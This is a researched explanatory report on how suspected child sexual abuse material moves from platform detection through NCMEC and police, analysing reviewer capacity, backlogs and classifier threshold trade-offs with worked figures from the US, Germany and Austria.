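# Human review capacity and the automated detection of child sexual abuse material

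## How a suspected file reaches a hotline and the police

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos and other depictions of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Possessing it is a crime in most countries, though the legal definition varies. Most of what the authorities learn about its circulation online now comes from technology companies, whose software scans what users upload and flags suspected files. People at the companies, specialist hotlines and police units then have to look at the files, decide whether they are illegal, work out who uploaded them and choose which cases to pursue. Many people in the field believe too few people do this work, and that the shortage limits how many children the system can protect.

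### The organisations

Most reports go first to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit in Virginia, because the largest platforms are American. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it received 21.3 million reports that year, all but about 170,000 of them from companies.

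A report is a single submission, which may contain no files, one file or many. The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of offenders. The Belgian federal police, for example, once received more than 500 reports about one person within five months (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024). *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, the Stanford study that gives this example, is still one of the fullest outside accounts of how the process works. The researchers interviewed 66 people, including platform staff, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Only about a quarter of the people they approached agreed to talk. All but one of the US police officers interviewed specialised in crimes against children, so the study may understate the trouble that other officers have with these reports.

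When NCMEC can link a report to a US state, it usually sends the report to one of the 61 Internet Crimes Against Children (ICAC) task forces, regional units that support local police, or to a federal agency. Reports with no clear location go to federal law enforcement. In 2025, 77% of reports involved uploads by users outside the United States, and NCMEC has arrangements with police in 170 countries and territories to receive them. In Germany, reports go to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), and in Britain, to the National Crime Agency (NCA). Staff at these agencies check each report against national law, try to find a name and address for the account, and hand the case to regional or local police.

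The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that runs a hotline, takes reports from the public, searches the web itself and asks hosting companies to remove what its analysts confirm as CSAM. An image that someone in Leeds uploads to an American social network will normally reach British police through NCMEC and the NCA, without passing through the IWF. People often report pages hosted in another country, and INHOPE, a network of 50 hotlines across six continents with NCMEC among its founding members, helps national hotlines deal with these reports.

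### The duty to report, and no duty to search

The US federal statute 18 USC 2258A requires American companies to report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline when they become aware of it on their services. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. The statute states explicitly that companies do not have to search for such material or activity.

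Congress has deliberately not required platforms to scan for CSAM. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally bars the government from searching people's property and communications without a warrant, and the government cannot avoid that limit by ordering a private firm to search. If Congress made scanning compulsory, courts could treat the platforms as agents of the state and throw out the evidence they found. Grossman and colleagues conclude that a search mandate would be both unconstitutional and self-defeating. American platforms therefore scan voluntarily, and their practices differ widely. In 2023 Facebook submitted 17.8 million reports and Apple submitted 267. Grossman and colleagues caution against treating such figures as a measure of how much CSAM each company hosts, since they may reflect how hard each one looks.

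The European Union also leaves scanning to the platforms. A temporary exemption from its privacy rules for electronic communications allows them to scan private messages. The EU reinstated the exemption in July 2026, but not for encrypted messaging services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). It runs until 8 April 2028 while negotiators work on a permanent law, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*.

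### How machines find the material

Hash matching finds copies of files that people have already confirmed as CSAM. Software turns each confirmed file into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and stores the hashes in a list, without needing to keep the images. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the list.

The simplest kind of digital fingerprint, a cryptographic hash, detects only exact copies. Any change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and platforms routinely resize images on upload. Perceptual hashes, of which Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the best known, describe what the picture looks like, so a photograph and a compressed copy of it get similar fingerprints. The software reports a match when the distance between two fingerprints falls within a set tolerance. A wider tolerance catches more altered copies but also produces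 more false matches, where two different images happen to have similar fingerprints. PDQ, an open-source perceptual hash from Meta, lets each platform set its own tolerance.

Platforms use classifiers to find suspected CSAM that nobody has confirmed. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a new image, video or message is to be CSAM or to involve exploitation, and the platform flags whatever scores above a chosen threshold. Platforms have relied on only a few such tools, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) complain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that developers have published almost nothing about how well they work. They welcome the model card for a free image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026.

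Hash matching saves human time because people judge a file before its hash is listed, and software reuses that judgement each time the file reappears. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies, which held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. The same files often reappear many times. Imagery of one child has circulated for 20 years and has appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC. If that series held 100 images (an invented figure), reviewing each one three times would take 300 reviews, or one for roughly every 4,700 appearances.

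A person has to review every file a classifier flags, including those flagged wrongly. The average number of files reviewed for each true find is one divided by the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Reviewers therefore look at two files for every real one at a precision of 50%, and ten at 10%. In early tests of OpenAI's tool, reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That is about 1.4 files reviewed for each new one, counting only the flags where the model was most confident. Suppliers of free tools for finding new CSAM give them only to organisations that can review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST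 makes Coop, a tool for reviewing flagged content, so it has an interest in saying so.

Once a reviewer confirms a file that a classifier flagged, the platform can hash it and match later copies without another review. This saves work only if the file circulates, which is one reason newly generated AI images strain the system.

Matching saves moderators time only when a platform trusts the list and the matching tolerance enough to act on a match without rechecking it, and a company new to the work may have good reason not to. An NGO employee told Grossman and colleagues about a company that switched on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had more hits, many of them false, than its small moderation team could check in eight months. Platforms can also trust a classifier too much. Another platform in the study had been automatically submitting many files that its AI tool wrongly identified as CSAM,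 which shifted the work of checking them from its moderators to NCMEC. The platform ended up on NCMEC's public list of companies whose reports police could not use.

### One image, from upload to arrest

Suppose a user uploads an image to an American social network. The platform's scanner examines it first. If the hash matches, the software can remove the image, suspend the account and file a report within moments, without anyone at the company seeing the image. If only a classifier has flagged it, the image would ordinarily go to a moderator.

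The moderator has to decide whether a file is apparent CSAM. This can be hard because US law depends partly on whether a picture is a "lascivious exhibition", and platforms often give moderators little specific guidance on how to tell an innocent family photograph from one that meets the test. If the moderator thinks the file is apparent CSAM, the company reports it and can tick a box to record that a person viewed it. The box matters because US court rulings limit what NCMEC and the police may open without a warrant. The company largely decides what else to include in the report. The internet address from which the user uploaded the image is more useful than the one from which they last logged in, but companies new to reporting often send only the login address.

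At NCMEC, software reads the report's fields to work out which country or US state it belongs to. For most countries and most reports, it then forwards the report with no initial analysis. Many reports that contain a file from a known series reach police within minutes. According to what NCMEC staff told Grossman and colleagues in early 2024, the rest join a queue that puts reports with information about a victim near the front, and analysts usually clear these within a few days. If the platform's report was automated and NCMEC forwarded it without analysis, the first person to look at an image may be a police officer.

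An analyst who handles a report labels any file that NCMEC is allowed to open, recording the type of content and the child's estimated age range so that police can put the worst cases first. The analyst also checks whether the same email or internet address appears in other reports, because two police forces may otherwise investigate the same person without knowing about each other. Software finds the matches, but a person has to judge them, since thousands of matches on an obviously invented email address mean nothing. NCMEC then grades the report as a referral if it holds enough for police to act on, or as informational if it lacks the necessary detail or concerns imagery that many people have already reported.

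Outside the United States, the report usually goes next to a national police centre such as the BKA or the NCA. In the United States, an ICAC task force reads it first, then investigates the case itself, passes it to a local department or sets it aside. The police start with an account and a file, and must identify the person behind them. An investigator may have to subpoena an internet provider to find out which customer was using an IP address, and establishing which force has jurisdiction can alone take several subpoenas. Investigators may then obtain warrants to search the account and, after that, the suspect's home.

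Officers who search a home seize phones, computers and drives, and a forensic examiner copies and searches them. This is often where police learn whether the suspect has only collected images or has also abused a child. The work is slow, and one task force officer told Grossman and colleagues that a single report can take about six months of warrants, interviews and device examinations before anyone has identified the victims. A 2023 US Department of Justice strategy document also attributes delays to limited forensic resources. Police may arrest the suspect on the day of the search or only once the examiner has finished.

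Estimates of how many reports sent to ICAC task forces end in an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. The lower figure comes from congressional testimony and the higher from one officer, so neither is firm. A low rate is partly to be expected, because many reports concern duplicates, old images or people who shared something in outrage. But one investigation that began with a single uploaded image ended in five arrests, and a report like that may contain nothing that distinguishes it from the others awaiting review.

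### What it means for one stage to limit the system

In a chain of stages, the stage with the least capacity is the binding constraint and limits the output of the whole system. Adding capacity there raises that output, while adding it elsewhere changes little.

Suppose a hotline's analysts can assess 400 reports a day, one in ten of which merits an investigation, and a police unit can take on 50 cases a day. The analysts find 40 cases, so review capacity limits the number of investigations. If the hotline hires enough analysts to assess 500 reports a day, they find 50 cases and investigations rise by a quarter. If it hires enough to assess 600, they find 60 cases, but the police can still take only 50, so police capacity becomes the limit and the backlog grows by ten cases a day. In general, the number of investigations is the smaller of *pR* and *I*, where *R* is the number of reports that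 analysts can review, *p* is the share worth investigating and *I* is the number of investigations the police can carry out.

The example counts all cases equally, but real cases differ greatly in importance, which matters when deciding what to fund. Suppose that one in 20 of the unit's investigations leads to a child in current danger. Fifty investigations a day would then reach two or three such children. If analysts used spare hours to give the police better information, and the rate rose to one in ten, the same unit would reach five without any extra detectives. Grossman and colleagues found that officers have too many reports and also cannot tell which of two nearly identical ones conceals ongoing abuse. They think this difficulty in telling reports apart is the main problem. More review can therefore help even when investigators are in short supply, provided that reviewers spend the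 time sorting cases and not just passing more of them along.

Whether human review is the limit also depends on the organisation. It plainly was for the small company with eight months of matches to check. But a former police officer who now works for a platform told the Stanford interviewers that ten times as many detectives would all have been kept busy, suggesting a shortage of investigators instead. The claim that human review limits the whole system therefore has to be tested separately for the platform, the hotline, the national police centre and the local unit. Each test has to consider whether the real shortage is of investigators, forensic examiners or usable information.

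## Measuring the load and finding the stage that limits the system

To find out whether reviewers are the bottleneck at an organisation, one needs to know how much work arrives, how much its staff finish and how much is waiting. Most published figures cover only arrivals. They usually count reports, although the work per report can range from a second of machine time to months of police work.

### What moves the number of reports

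The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Most of the 43% drop in 2024 reflects a change in reporting rather than a fall in abuse. When a picture or video goes viral, thousands of people may share it within days, many of them in anger or as a bad joke, and platforms used to send a report about each share. NCMEC now lets companies bundle these shares into a single report, and Meta, by far the largest reporter, did so. By NCMEC's own adjustment, the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling accounts for a little over half of the drop. Encryption probably explains part of the rest, because Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default at the end of 2023 and cannot scan encrypted messages.

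Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total, according to NCMEC. One of those five can therefore change the worldwide total by changing its practices.

Changes in the law also affect the number of reports, though not always as people expect. When EU privacy rules first barred platforms from scanning private messages, in December 2020, reports to NCMEC about EU countries fell by about 58%, and they stayed low until the EU passed a temporary exemption. When the exemption lapsed in April 2026, the BKA warned of a drastic decline. But *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) published monthly figures that had dipped only slightly, and the BKA could find no concrete link between the dip and the lapse. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other legal grounds.

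In the United States, the REPORT Act increased reports of child sex trafficking by making them compulsory. Platforms filed 8,480 in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year of the requirement, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the higher figure closer to reality, which is plausible, although the legal duty also gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases.

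OpenAI sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. The number of pieces of content in those reports rose from 3,252 to 74,559, or about 23-fold, so part of the jump came from putting fewer items in each report. OpenAI attributed the growth to more users, more ways to upload images, and its own investment in reviewing and acting on reports. If that investment did contribute, a company's report count depends partly on its review capacity, and a company with too few reviewers could appear to have less abuse material than it does.

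Meta also publishes the number of items it takes action on, which was 33.2 million in the first half of 2026. An item is a single piece of content that broke the company's rules. Those rules are broader than the criminal law, and one report can cover many items, so this number and a count of reports measure different things.

Between 2024 and 2025 the CyberTipline total rose by only about 800,000, but the mix of reports changed much more. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, rose by 158%, or roughly 860,000, to 1.4 million. Amazon's AI division added 1.1 million reports that contained nothing police could act on. These increases exceed the rise in the total, so reports of other kinds must have fallen. The remaining work may well have become harder. Hash matching cannot help with a new conversation between an adult and a child, so a person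 has to read it.

### How much viewing the repeats save

The number of files is a better guide to the amount of viewing than the number of reports. Companies attached 61.8 million files to their reports in 2025, about 2.9 per report. Of these, 29.4 million were images, 26.3 million were videos and 6.1 million were other files. NCMEC also counts unique images and videos, excluding repeats.

The table below converts those counts into viewing time, at ten seconds per image and one minute per video. Both times are invented, and real ones vary widely.

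| | Submitted | Unique | Share unique | Hours to view every copy | Hours to view each unique file once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 29.4 million | 13.9 million | 48% | 82,000 | 39,000 |
| Videos | 26.3 million | 7.3 million | 28% | 438,000 | 122,000 |
| Both | 55.7 million | 21.2 million | 38% | 520,000 | 160,000 |

Removing repeats cuts the number of files by 62% and, on these assumptions, the viewing time by 69%. Viewing time falls further because videos take longer to watch than images and repeat more often. If an analyst can view material for 1,000 hours a year, NCMEC would need 520 analysts without this step and 160 with it. About three-quarters of the remaining time would go on video, so a modest reduction in the time spent on each video would save more time overall than a large reduction for each image.

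The estimate of 160,000 hours is still probably too high, because the count of unique files for 2025 includes files that analysts labelled in earlier years and don't need to review again. NCMEC had labelled more than 77.1 million files by the end of 2025, of which about 62.5 million date from earlier years. However, files intended for the shared hash list get repeated reviews, so some new files take more time than the table allows.

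Subtracting the 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled in 2025 from the year's 21.2 million unique files does not give the number left unexamined. If just under a third of the unique files already had labels from earlier years, the analysts could have labelled everything new. Some of the files they labelled may also have arrived before 2025, and the warrant rules bar NCMEC from opening some files. To know whether NCMEC is keeping up, one would need the number of files that it could lawfully open and had not yet labelled, at both the start and the end of the year.

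NCMEC says it sent police more than 18.8 million referrals in 2025 and designated more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Together, these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received that year by about two million, possibly because some reports were left over from 2024 or went to more than one agency. Dividing 18.8 million by 21.3 million therefore does not give the share of reports that police could use.

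### The German funnel

Germany publishes enough data to follow reports a stage further. The BKA received 55,635 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and 205,728 in 2024. In 2024 its staff found 106,353 reports, or 52%, to be criminally relevant under German law, according to the interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). The BKA then passed cases to state police about 16,000 times, its president, Holger Münch, said in heise's *Sexual abuse*. That is about eight cases for every 100 reports received.

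The other 48% of reports do not measure how often detection software is wrong, though critics often treat them as mistakes. Meister puts them under a heading that calls half of the reports false, and quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, who objects that they intrude on the intimate privacy of minors. The privacy objection is serious, since a company and an agency may have examined private material that broke no German law.

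American companies report what appears to be illegal under US law, which protects everyone under 18. German law treats material showing children under 14 and material showing teenagers as separate offences, and it exempts some images that teenagers make consensually for their own use. A classifier can therefore flag an image correctly under US law and still produce a report that a German officer sets aside. Many reports also come from a hash match or a user complaint rather than a classifier.

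Suppose a platform sends 100 reports to Germany, of which 40 come from a classifier and 36 of those 40 are correct under US law, so the classifier's precision is 90%. German officers might still find only 52 of the 100 relevant, and nobody could calculate the classifier's precision from that number. Measuring precision requires a reviewer to judge each file the classifier flagged, using the law the classifier was meant to apply. Some of the 48% are no doubt plain errors, but the German figures don't show how many.

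BKA staff handled 99,375 reports in 2024 that turned out not to be relevant, or about 270 a day. Each took up some of their time, whether it arose from a software error or a difference between two legal systems.

Police probably merged many reports into single cases, which would explain much of the fall from 106,353 relevant reports to about 16,000 cases. A company may send a separate report each time a person uploads something, and several companies may report the same person. Münch said that 75% of leads currently end with an identified suspect. If that share applies to the relevant reports, about 80,000 of them led to a suspect, or five reports per case. This calculation is rough because the 75% may refer to a different set of leads, but it suggests that the gap consists mainly of repeat reports about the same people, plus some 26,000 reports that led to nobody.

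The 16,000 cases are also only part of German police work on this material. Police recorded 42,854 cases involving child abuse material in 2024 and 9,601 involving material showing teenagers. Leads also come from hotlines and from the police's own investigations. The Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025) explains that police enter a case in the statistics only when they hand it to prosecutors, so a case in the 2024 figures may have begun with a report from 2023. Dividing the year's cases by the year's reports therefore does not give a success rate.

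Two official German counts of tips can differ several-fold. The BKA and the German hotlines together recorded 31,536 tips about child abuse material online in 2024 and 49,231 in 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *49.231 Hinweise auf kinderpornografische Inhalte in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figure is less than a sixth of the number of reports NCMEC sent to the BKA that year, so the two figures clearly count different things.

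According to the BKA's July 2026 report, police counted 20,051 minors as victims of sexual abuse in 2025, up from 19,344 (The Standard, *AI playing a growing role in child sexual abuse, German report warns*, 2026). Cases involving child abuse material fell slightly to 41,677, while cases involving material showing teenagers rose by a fifth to 11,515, according to *Zahlen und Fakten* (2026), a fact sheet from UBSKM, the federal commissioner against child sexual abuse. The headline of Patzig's *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* (2026) attributes the record number of cases involving material showing teenagers to AI and describes investigators as reaching their limits.

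Cases, like reports, differ in the work they require. Of the 34,819 people whom police suspected in cases of child abuse material in 2025, 44% were under 18, and many of these minors had filmed themselves or passed something on without thinking. Talking to a 13-year-old and the parents takes up a detective's time, but it is a different job from searching an adult's home.

The combined total for the two kinds of material case barely changed, from about 54,000 in 2023 to 52,500 in 2024 and 53,200 in 2025, while relevant reports from NCMEC rose by 19% between 2023 and 2024 alone. This could mean that police units or their forensic laboratories were already at capacity, but also that most of the extra reports were duplicates or that the extra cases had not yet reached prosecutors. The pattern gives reason to doubt that adding reviewers at the BKA would by itself produce many more cases, but it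 is not conclusive.

### How a small shortfall becomes a long wait

Reviewers fall behind when material arrives faster than they can review it. Even a small gap matters because the backlog accumulates, and annual totals cannot show whether this is happening.

Take a hotline with ten analysts, each of whom handles 60 reports a day. Together they can finish 600. If 660 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 15,000 after 250 working days, which is about a year. In general,

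*B* = (*A* − *nc*) × *t*

where *B* is the backlog, *A* the number of reports that arrive each day, *n* the number of analysts, *c* the number each can handle in a day and *t* the number of working days. The formula holds as long as arrivals exceed capacity and the backlog starts at zero.

Even though the team can handle 91% of the reports that arrive, the backlog reaches 15,000 by the end of the year. If the team works through reports in order at 600 a day, one that arrives then waits 25 working days, or five weeks. A manager who watches only output would see nothing wrong, because the team has finished 600 reports every day.

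A small increase in handling time can greatly enlarge the backlog. An analyst who reviews 60 reports in an eight-hour day spends eight minutes on each. If a new rule adds one minute per report, perhaps for an extra form, each analyst finishes about 53 a day, the team finishes 533, and the backlog grows by 127 a day. After 250 days it reaches nearly 32,000, more than double the original figure, with the same arrivals and staff. Handling time should therefore be one of the first things a review team measures, but official statistics seldom include it.

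A team whose capacity equals average arrivals will accumulate a queue, because reports come in bursts. Analysts cannot save spare hours from a quiet day for a day when a video goes viral.

Reports also lose value while they wait, because police can trace an internet address only while the provider still holds the record of which customer used it. Münch, who advocates making German providers keep these records for three months, expects the change to raise the share of leads that identify a suspect from 75% to 95%. If he is right, the BKA could identify about a quarter more suspects without hiring more reviewers, and the state police would have correspondingly more people to investigate. In July 2026 the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, expected parliament to vote on the plan that autumn.

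### Finding the limiting stage

The most direct evidence of which stage limits the system is where work piles up. If 15,000 reports are waiting for a hotline's analysts while detectives take up each finished case on the day it arrives, the analysts are the limit. The detectives are the limit if the analysts finish each day's reports but 3,000 finished cases are waiting for a detective. One has to count the items waiting at each stage on the same day, because annual totals cannot distinguish these two situations.

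Waiting times provide a check on those counts. Under Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of items waiting in a steady system equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If a police unit starts 50 cases a day and has a steady queue of 3,000, the average wait must be 60 working days. If the unit reports ten days, either somebody has miscounted or the figure leaves out many cases, such as those that nobody ever opened.

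It also helps to measure the time spent working on a case separately from the time it spends waiting. A six-month investigation may involve only a few weeks of work, with the rest spent waiting for an internet provider to answer a subpoena or for a forensic examiner to start on a phone. The news agency dpa's *Kinderpornografie* (2026) describes a man suspected of killing a 13-year-old girl. Police had become aware of him over abuse images long before, but the investigation dragged on because the data took so long to evaluate. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it does show that a report can pass review and still wait at a later stage, with grave consequences.

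Published waiting times tend to cover the easier stages. NCMEC, for example, reports that companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove images and videos after it notified them. That average does not show how long a report waits for an analyst or a detective.

Idle staff would be strong evidence that an earlier stage limits the system, but detectives rarely look idle, because a unit short of good cases will take on weaker ones or start its own undercover work. A better test is to ask what a detective would do if a strong new case arrived tomorrow. A detective who would have to put another case aside is at capacity, while one who would welcome the new one probably needs better leads from the reviewers.

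Backlog counts miss some unreviewed reports. A unit that closes low-priority reports unread has no recorded backlog, and an organisation that forwards reports without analysis, as NCMEC does for most countries, passes its backlog to the next organisation. A fair comparison therefore requires the number of reports that each stage closed unread, and the reasons. The limit may also differ by type of material, so that a hotline keeps up easily with images while its videos wait for weeks.

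### What the staffing figures allow

All of this requires figures for both staffing and load, and the two seldom appear together. In the United States, NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to a particular state in 2025. Spread evenly over the 61 ICAC task forces, that would be about 31,000 each, or 125 every working day. The actual distribution is far from even, and some of the reports go to other agencies. But with an average this high, officers probably could not investigate more than a small fraction of the reports they receive, however well sorted.

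In Germany, Münch said in 2025 that the BKA had increased its staff in this area, while heise described its officials as already overwhelmed by the volume of reports. In September 2026, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, a parliamentary question from the AfD party (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), asked for figures that would show how these two accounts fit together. These were the number of filled posts in the BKA's specialist group, the average time from a report's arrival to its transfer to a state, and the number of relevant reports that led to investigations, searches and charges. The Deutscher Bundestag's *BKA-Zentralstellenfunktion bei Kampf gegen Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) reports that a government answer on the BKA's role, printed paper 21/8321, followed by early October. Prosecutors and courts are the hardest part of the chain to measure, because national statistics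 do not generally break down their concluded cases by offence. In 2025 the government could not say how many cases of child abuse material prosecutors had dropped since a 2024 reform allowed them to drop minor ones.

Austrian figures allow a rare direct comparison of staff with load. The federal police set up a unit for sexual offences and child abuse material in 2018 with five posts. The unit still had five posts in February 2026, all filled and equivalent to 4.75 full-time staff, according to the interior minister's reply to parliament (Karner, 2026). NCMEC reports linked to Austria rose 37% in two years, from 15,882 in 2023 to 18,276 in 2024 and 21,830 in 2025.

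If each full-time officer works 220 days a year, the 2025 load comes to about 21 reports per officer per day, or 23 minutes for each. The 2023 load would have come to 15 a day, or 32 minutes each, with the same staff. The true time per report is probably shorter, because the unit also handles other sexual offences. In that time, the unit has to do everything needed to identify the offender or victim before it passes the case to a regional force. It cannot skip the weaker reports, because Austrian law obliges police to look into every initial suspicion of an offence that the state prosecutes on its own initiative.

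These figures are among the strongest published evidence that staff at a national police centre are short of time, but they do not prove that the unit is the stage that limits Austrian investigations. Many of the reports may be duplicates that an officer can close in seconds, and the regional forces that receive the cases may be even further behind. Karner's reply gives no queue length or waiting time, and the ministry keeps no count of how many NCMEC reports ended in a completed investigation.

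## Setting a classifier's threshold when review time is fixed

The Austrian unit has to deal with every report, but a platform has more control over its reviewers' workload because it sets its classifier's threshold. A lower threshold catches more CSAM but also sends reviewers more innocent pictures. CSAM makes up such a small share of uploads that lowering the threshold can multiply the reviewers' work a hundredfold.

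### Why most flags are wrong when the target is rare

How many of a classifier's flags are correct depends on the base rate *b* (the share of all scanned items that are CSAM), the recall *r* (the share of the CSAM that the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate *f* (the share of innocent items that it flags). If a platform scans *N* items, *bN* of them are CSAM, and the classifier flags *rbN* of these. The other (1 − *b*)*N* items are innocent, and the classifier flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N* and leaves

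precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of *rb* to *f*. If a classifier's false-positive rate is a thousand times the base rate, nearly all of its flags will be wrong, however high its recall.

A hypothetical platform receives a billion images a day, 1,000 of them CSAM. Each reviewer spends six hours a day viewing flagged images, at 30 seconds per image, and so gets through 720 a day. The table compares two settings of the platform's classifier, using illustrative error rates.

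| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| CSAM images flagged per day | 800 | 600 |
| Innocent images flagged per day | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | 0.08% (1 in 1,250) | 5.7% (1 in 18) |
| Reviewers needed | about 1,390 | about 15 |
| CSAM images missed per day | 200 | 400 |

At the loose threshold the classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent images, and yet 1,249 of every 1,250 flags are false.

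The invented base rate of one in a million is not far from the rate a large company finds. According to the European Commission's *Bericht der Kommission an das Europäische Parlament und den Rat* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 of them as CSAM, or 2.7 per million. The true share is probably higher, since Microsoft can count only what it detects.

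Suppliers' figures are easy to misread for the same reason. Thorn, a US nonprofit that supplies detection software, claims that its classifier can reach 99% accuracy. The Commission repeats this claim and equates it with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the 99% means precision, then by the formula both figures can be right only when about one file in ten is CSAM. That might be true of a suspect's seized hard drive, which is one reason classifiers suit police work. On the invented platform, the same false-positive rate gives a precision of 0.08%. A buyer needs to know the false-positive rate and how common CSAM was in the test files.

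The same problem arises in a lawful and easier task, spotting ordinary photographs that contain a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested several ways of doing this. The best method that used both image and caption found 93.9% of the photographs containing a child, but it also flagged 35% of the others, and its precision was 35.2%. About one test photograph in six must therefore have shown a child. If only one in a thousand had, the same model's precision would have been under 0.3%.

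### How the number of reviewers fixes the threshold

At the loose threshold, the invented platform would find 200 more CSAM images a day than at the strict one, and it would need about 1,375 more reviewers. Each additional find would take 41 hours of viewing, compared with about nine minutes per find at the strict threshold.

Few managers would accept that, but the strict threshold misses 400 images a day. The loose threshold would catch 200 of those, or 73,000 a year. Any of them could be the only sign that a child is currently in danger. A missed file also never reaches the hash list.

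The platform cannot simply choose between these costs, because its staff can look at only so many images. If it has *n* reviewers who can each handle *c* items a day, the number of flags must satisfy

*N*(*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) ≤ *nc*

Nearly all the flags are false, so the left side is close to *Nf*, and the condition becomes roughly *f* ≤ *nc*/*N*. With 15 reviewers, *nc* is 10,800, and the platform can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 0.001%. Its engineers then set the threshold at the score that gives this rate, which also determines the classifier's recall. Twice as many reviewers would allow twice the false-positive rate, but the gain in recall depends on the classifier and may be small.

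*Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (Fraiman and Fraiman, 2026) proves a general version of this rule. To find as many rare items as possible with a limited number of checks, a team should rank items by how much more likely their features are among the rare items than among the rest, and flag from the top until capacity runs out. If flags exceed capacity and staff pick which ones to check at random, the paper shows that effective recall is the classifier's recall multiplied by the share of flags checked. At the loose threshold, fifteen reviewers would check about 1% of the flags and find about nine of the 1,000 images, compared with 600 at the strict threshold.

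Most of that loss disappears if the reviewers start with the highest scores. They would then see much the same images as under the strict threshold, and the effective threshold would be the score at which they stopped for the day. Reviewing images in order of arrival is close to selecting them at random from the queue, so a team that does this while over capacity loses most of the information in its classifier's scores.

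Fraiman and Fraiman got even better results by building the review limit into the classifier's training than by adjusting the threshold afterwards. They tested on credit card defaults, which are far more common than CSAM, so the gain may not be the same size for CSAM.

A smaller platform has much more freedom in setting its threshold. LinkedIn told the Commission that it had processed more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU in 2024 and identified one CSAM image among them. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 24,000 of those items, or 66 a day. At 30 seconds each, one person could check them in about half an hour a day, but that adds up to 200 hours a year, possibly for one or two real images. A platform with few uploads needs few reviewers, but when the base rate is this low, they spend nearly all their time on innocent material.

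Legal pressure pulls the other way, since American companies have reasons to report files they are unsure about.

### Finding more with the same reviewers

A platform can raise precision by scanning only accounts that already look suspicious, such as those that other users have reported or that have shared a known file. Suppose that 1% of the invented platform's images come from such accounts, including 300 of the 1,000 CSAM images. The base rate among these images would be 30 times higher than across the platform, and 15 reviewers could now check everything flagged at the loose threshold. They would find 240 CSAM images, compared with 600 if the platform scanned everything at the strict threshold. To reach 600, the suspicious accounts would have to hold 750 of the 1,000 CSAM images.

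A platform interested only in detection would do better to include the signals that mark an account as suspicious in the classifier's score than to scan only suspicious accounts. Including them in effect gives suspicious accounts a lower threshold and everyone else a higher one. The main argument for scanning only suspicious accounts is privacy, because the software would not examine 99% of images.

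The European Parliament has tried to write that approach into law. Amendments it adopted on 11 March 2026, published as *Amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*, would have let companies search private messages for new material or grooming only after a user, a trusted flagger or a child protection organisation had reported a specific communication or account. The amendments never took effect. Parliament rejected the whole extension of the scanning rules on 26 March by 311 votes to 228. When the proposal came back in the summer, 345 members voted to bar scanning for unknown CSAM and 237 voted against, but the measure needed 360 votes, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, campaigned against the scanning.

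Another approach is to put a second, more careful model between the classifier and the reviewers. Suppose the invented platform runs its classifier at the loose threshold and passes the million flagged images to a second model, which keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would receive 720 real images and about 10,000 false ones. Fifteen people could still check them all, and they would find 120 more real images a day than with the strict threshold alone.

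The gain depends on how accurately the second model classifies the images that the first wrongly flagged. If it kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, the platform would need 140 reviewers.

The better model takes too much computing to run on everything. The image-and-caption method for detecting children took 0.17 seconds per picture on one graphics card. At that speed, checking a billion pictures a day would take nearly 2,000 cards running around the clock, while checking only the million flagged by a faster classifier would take two.

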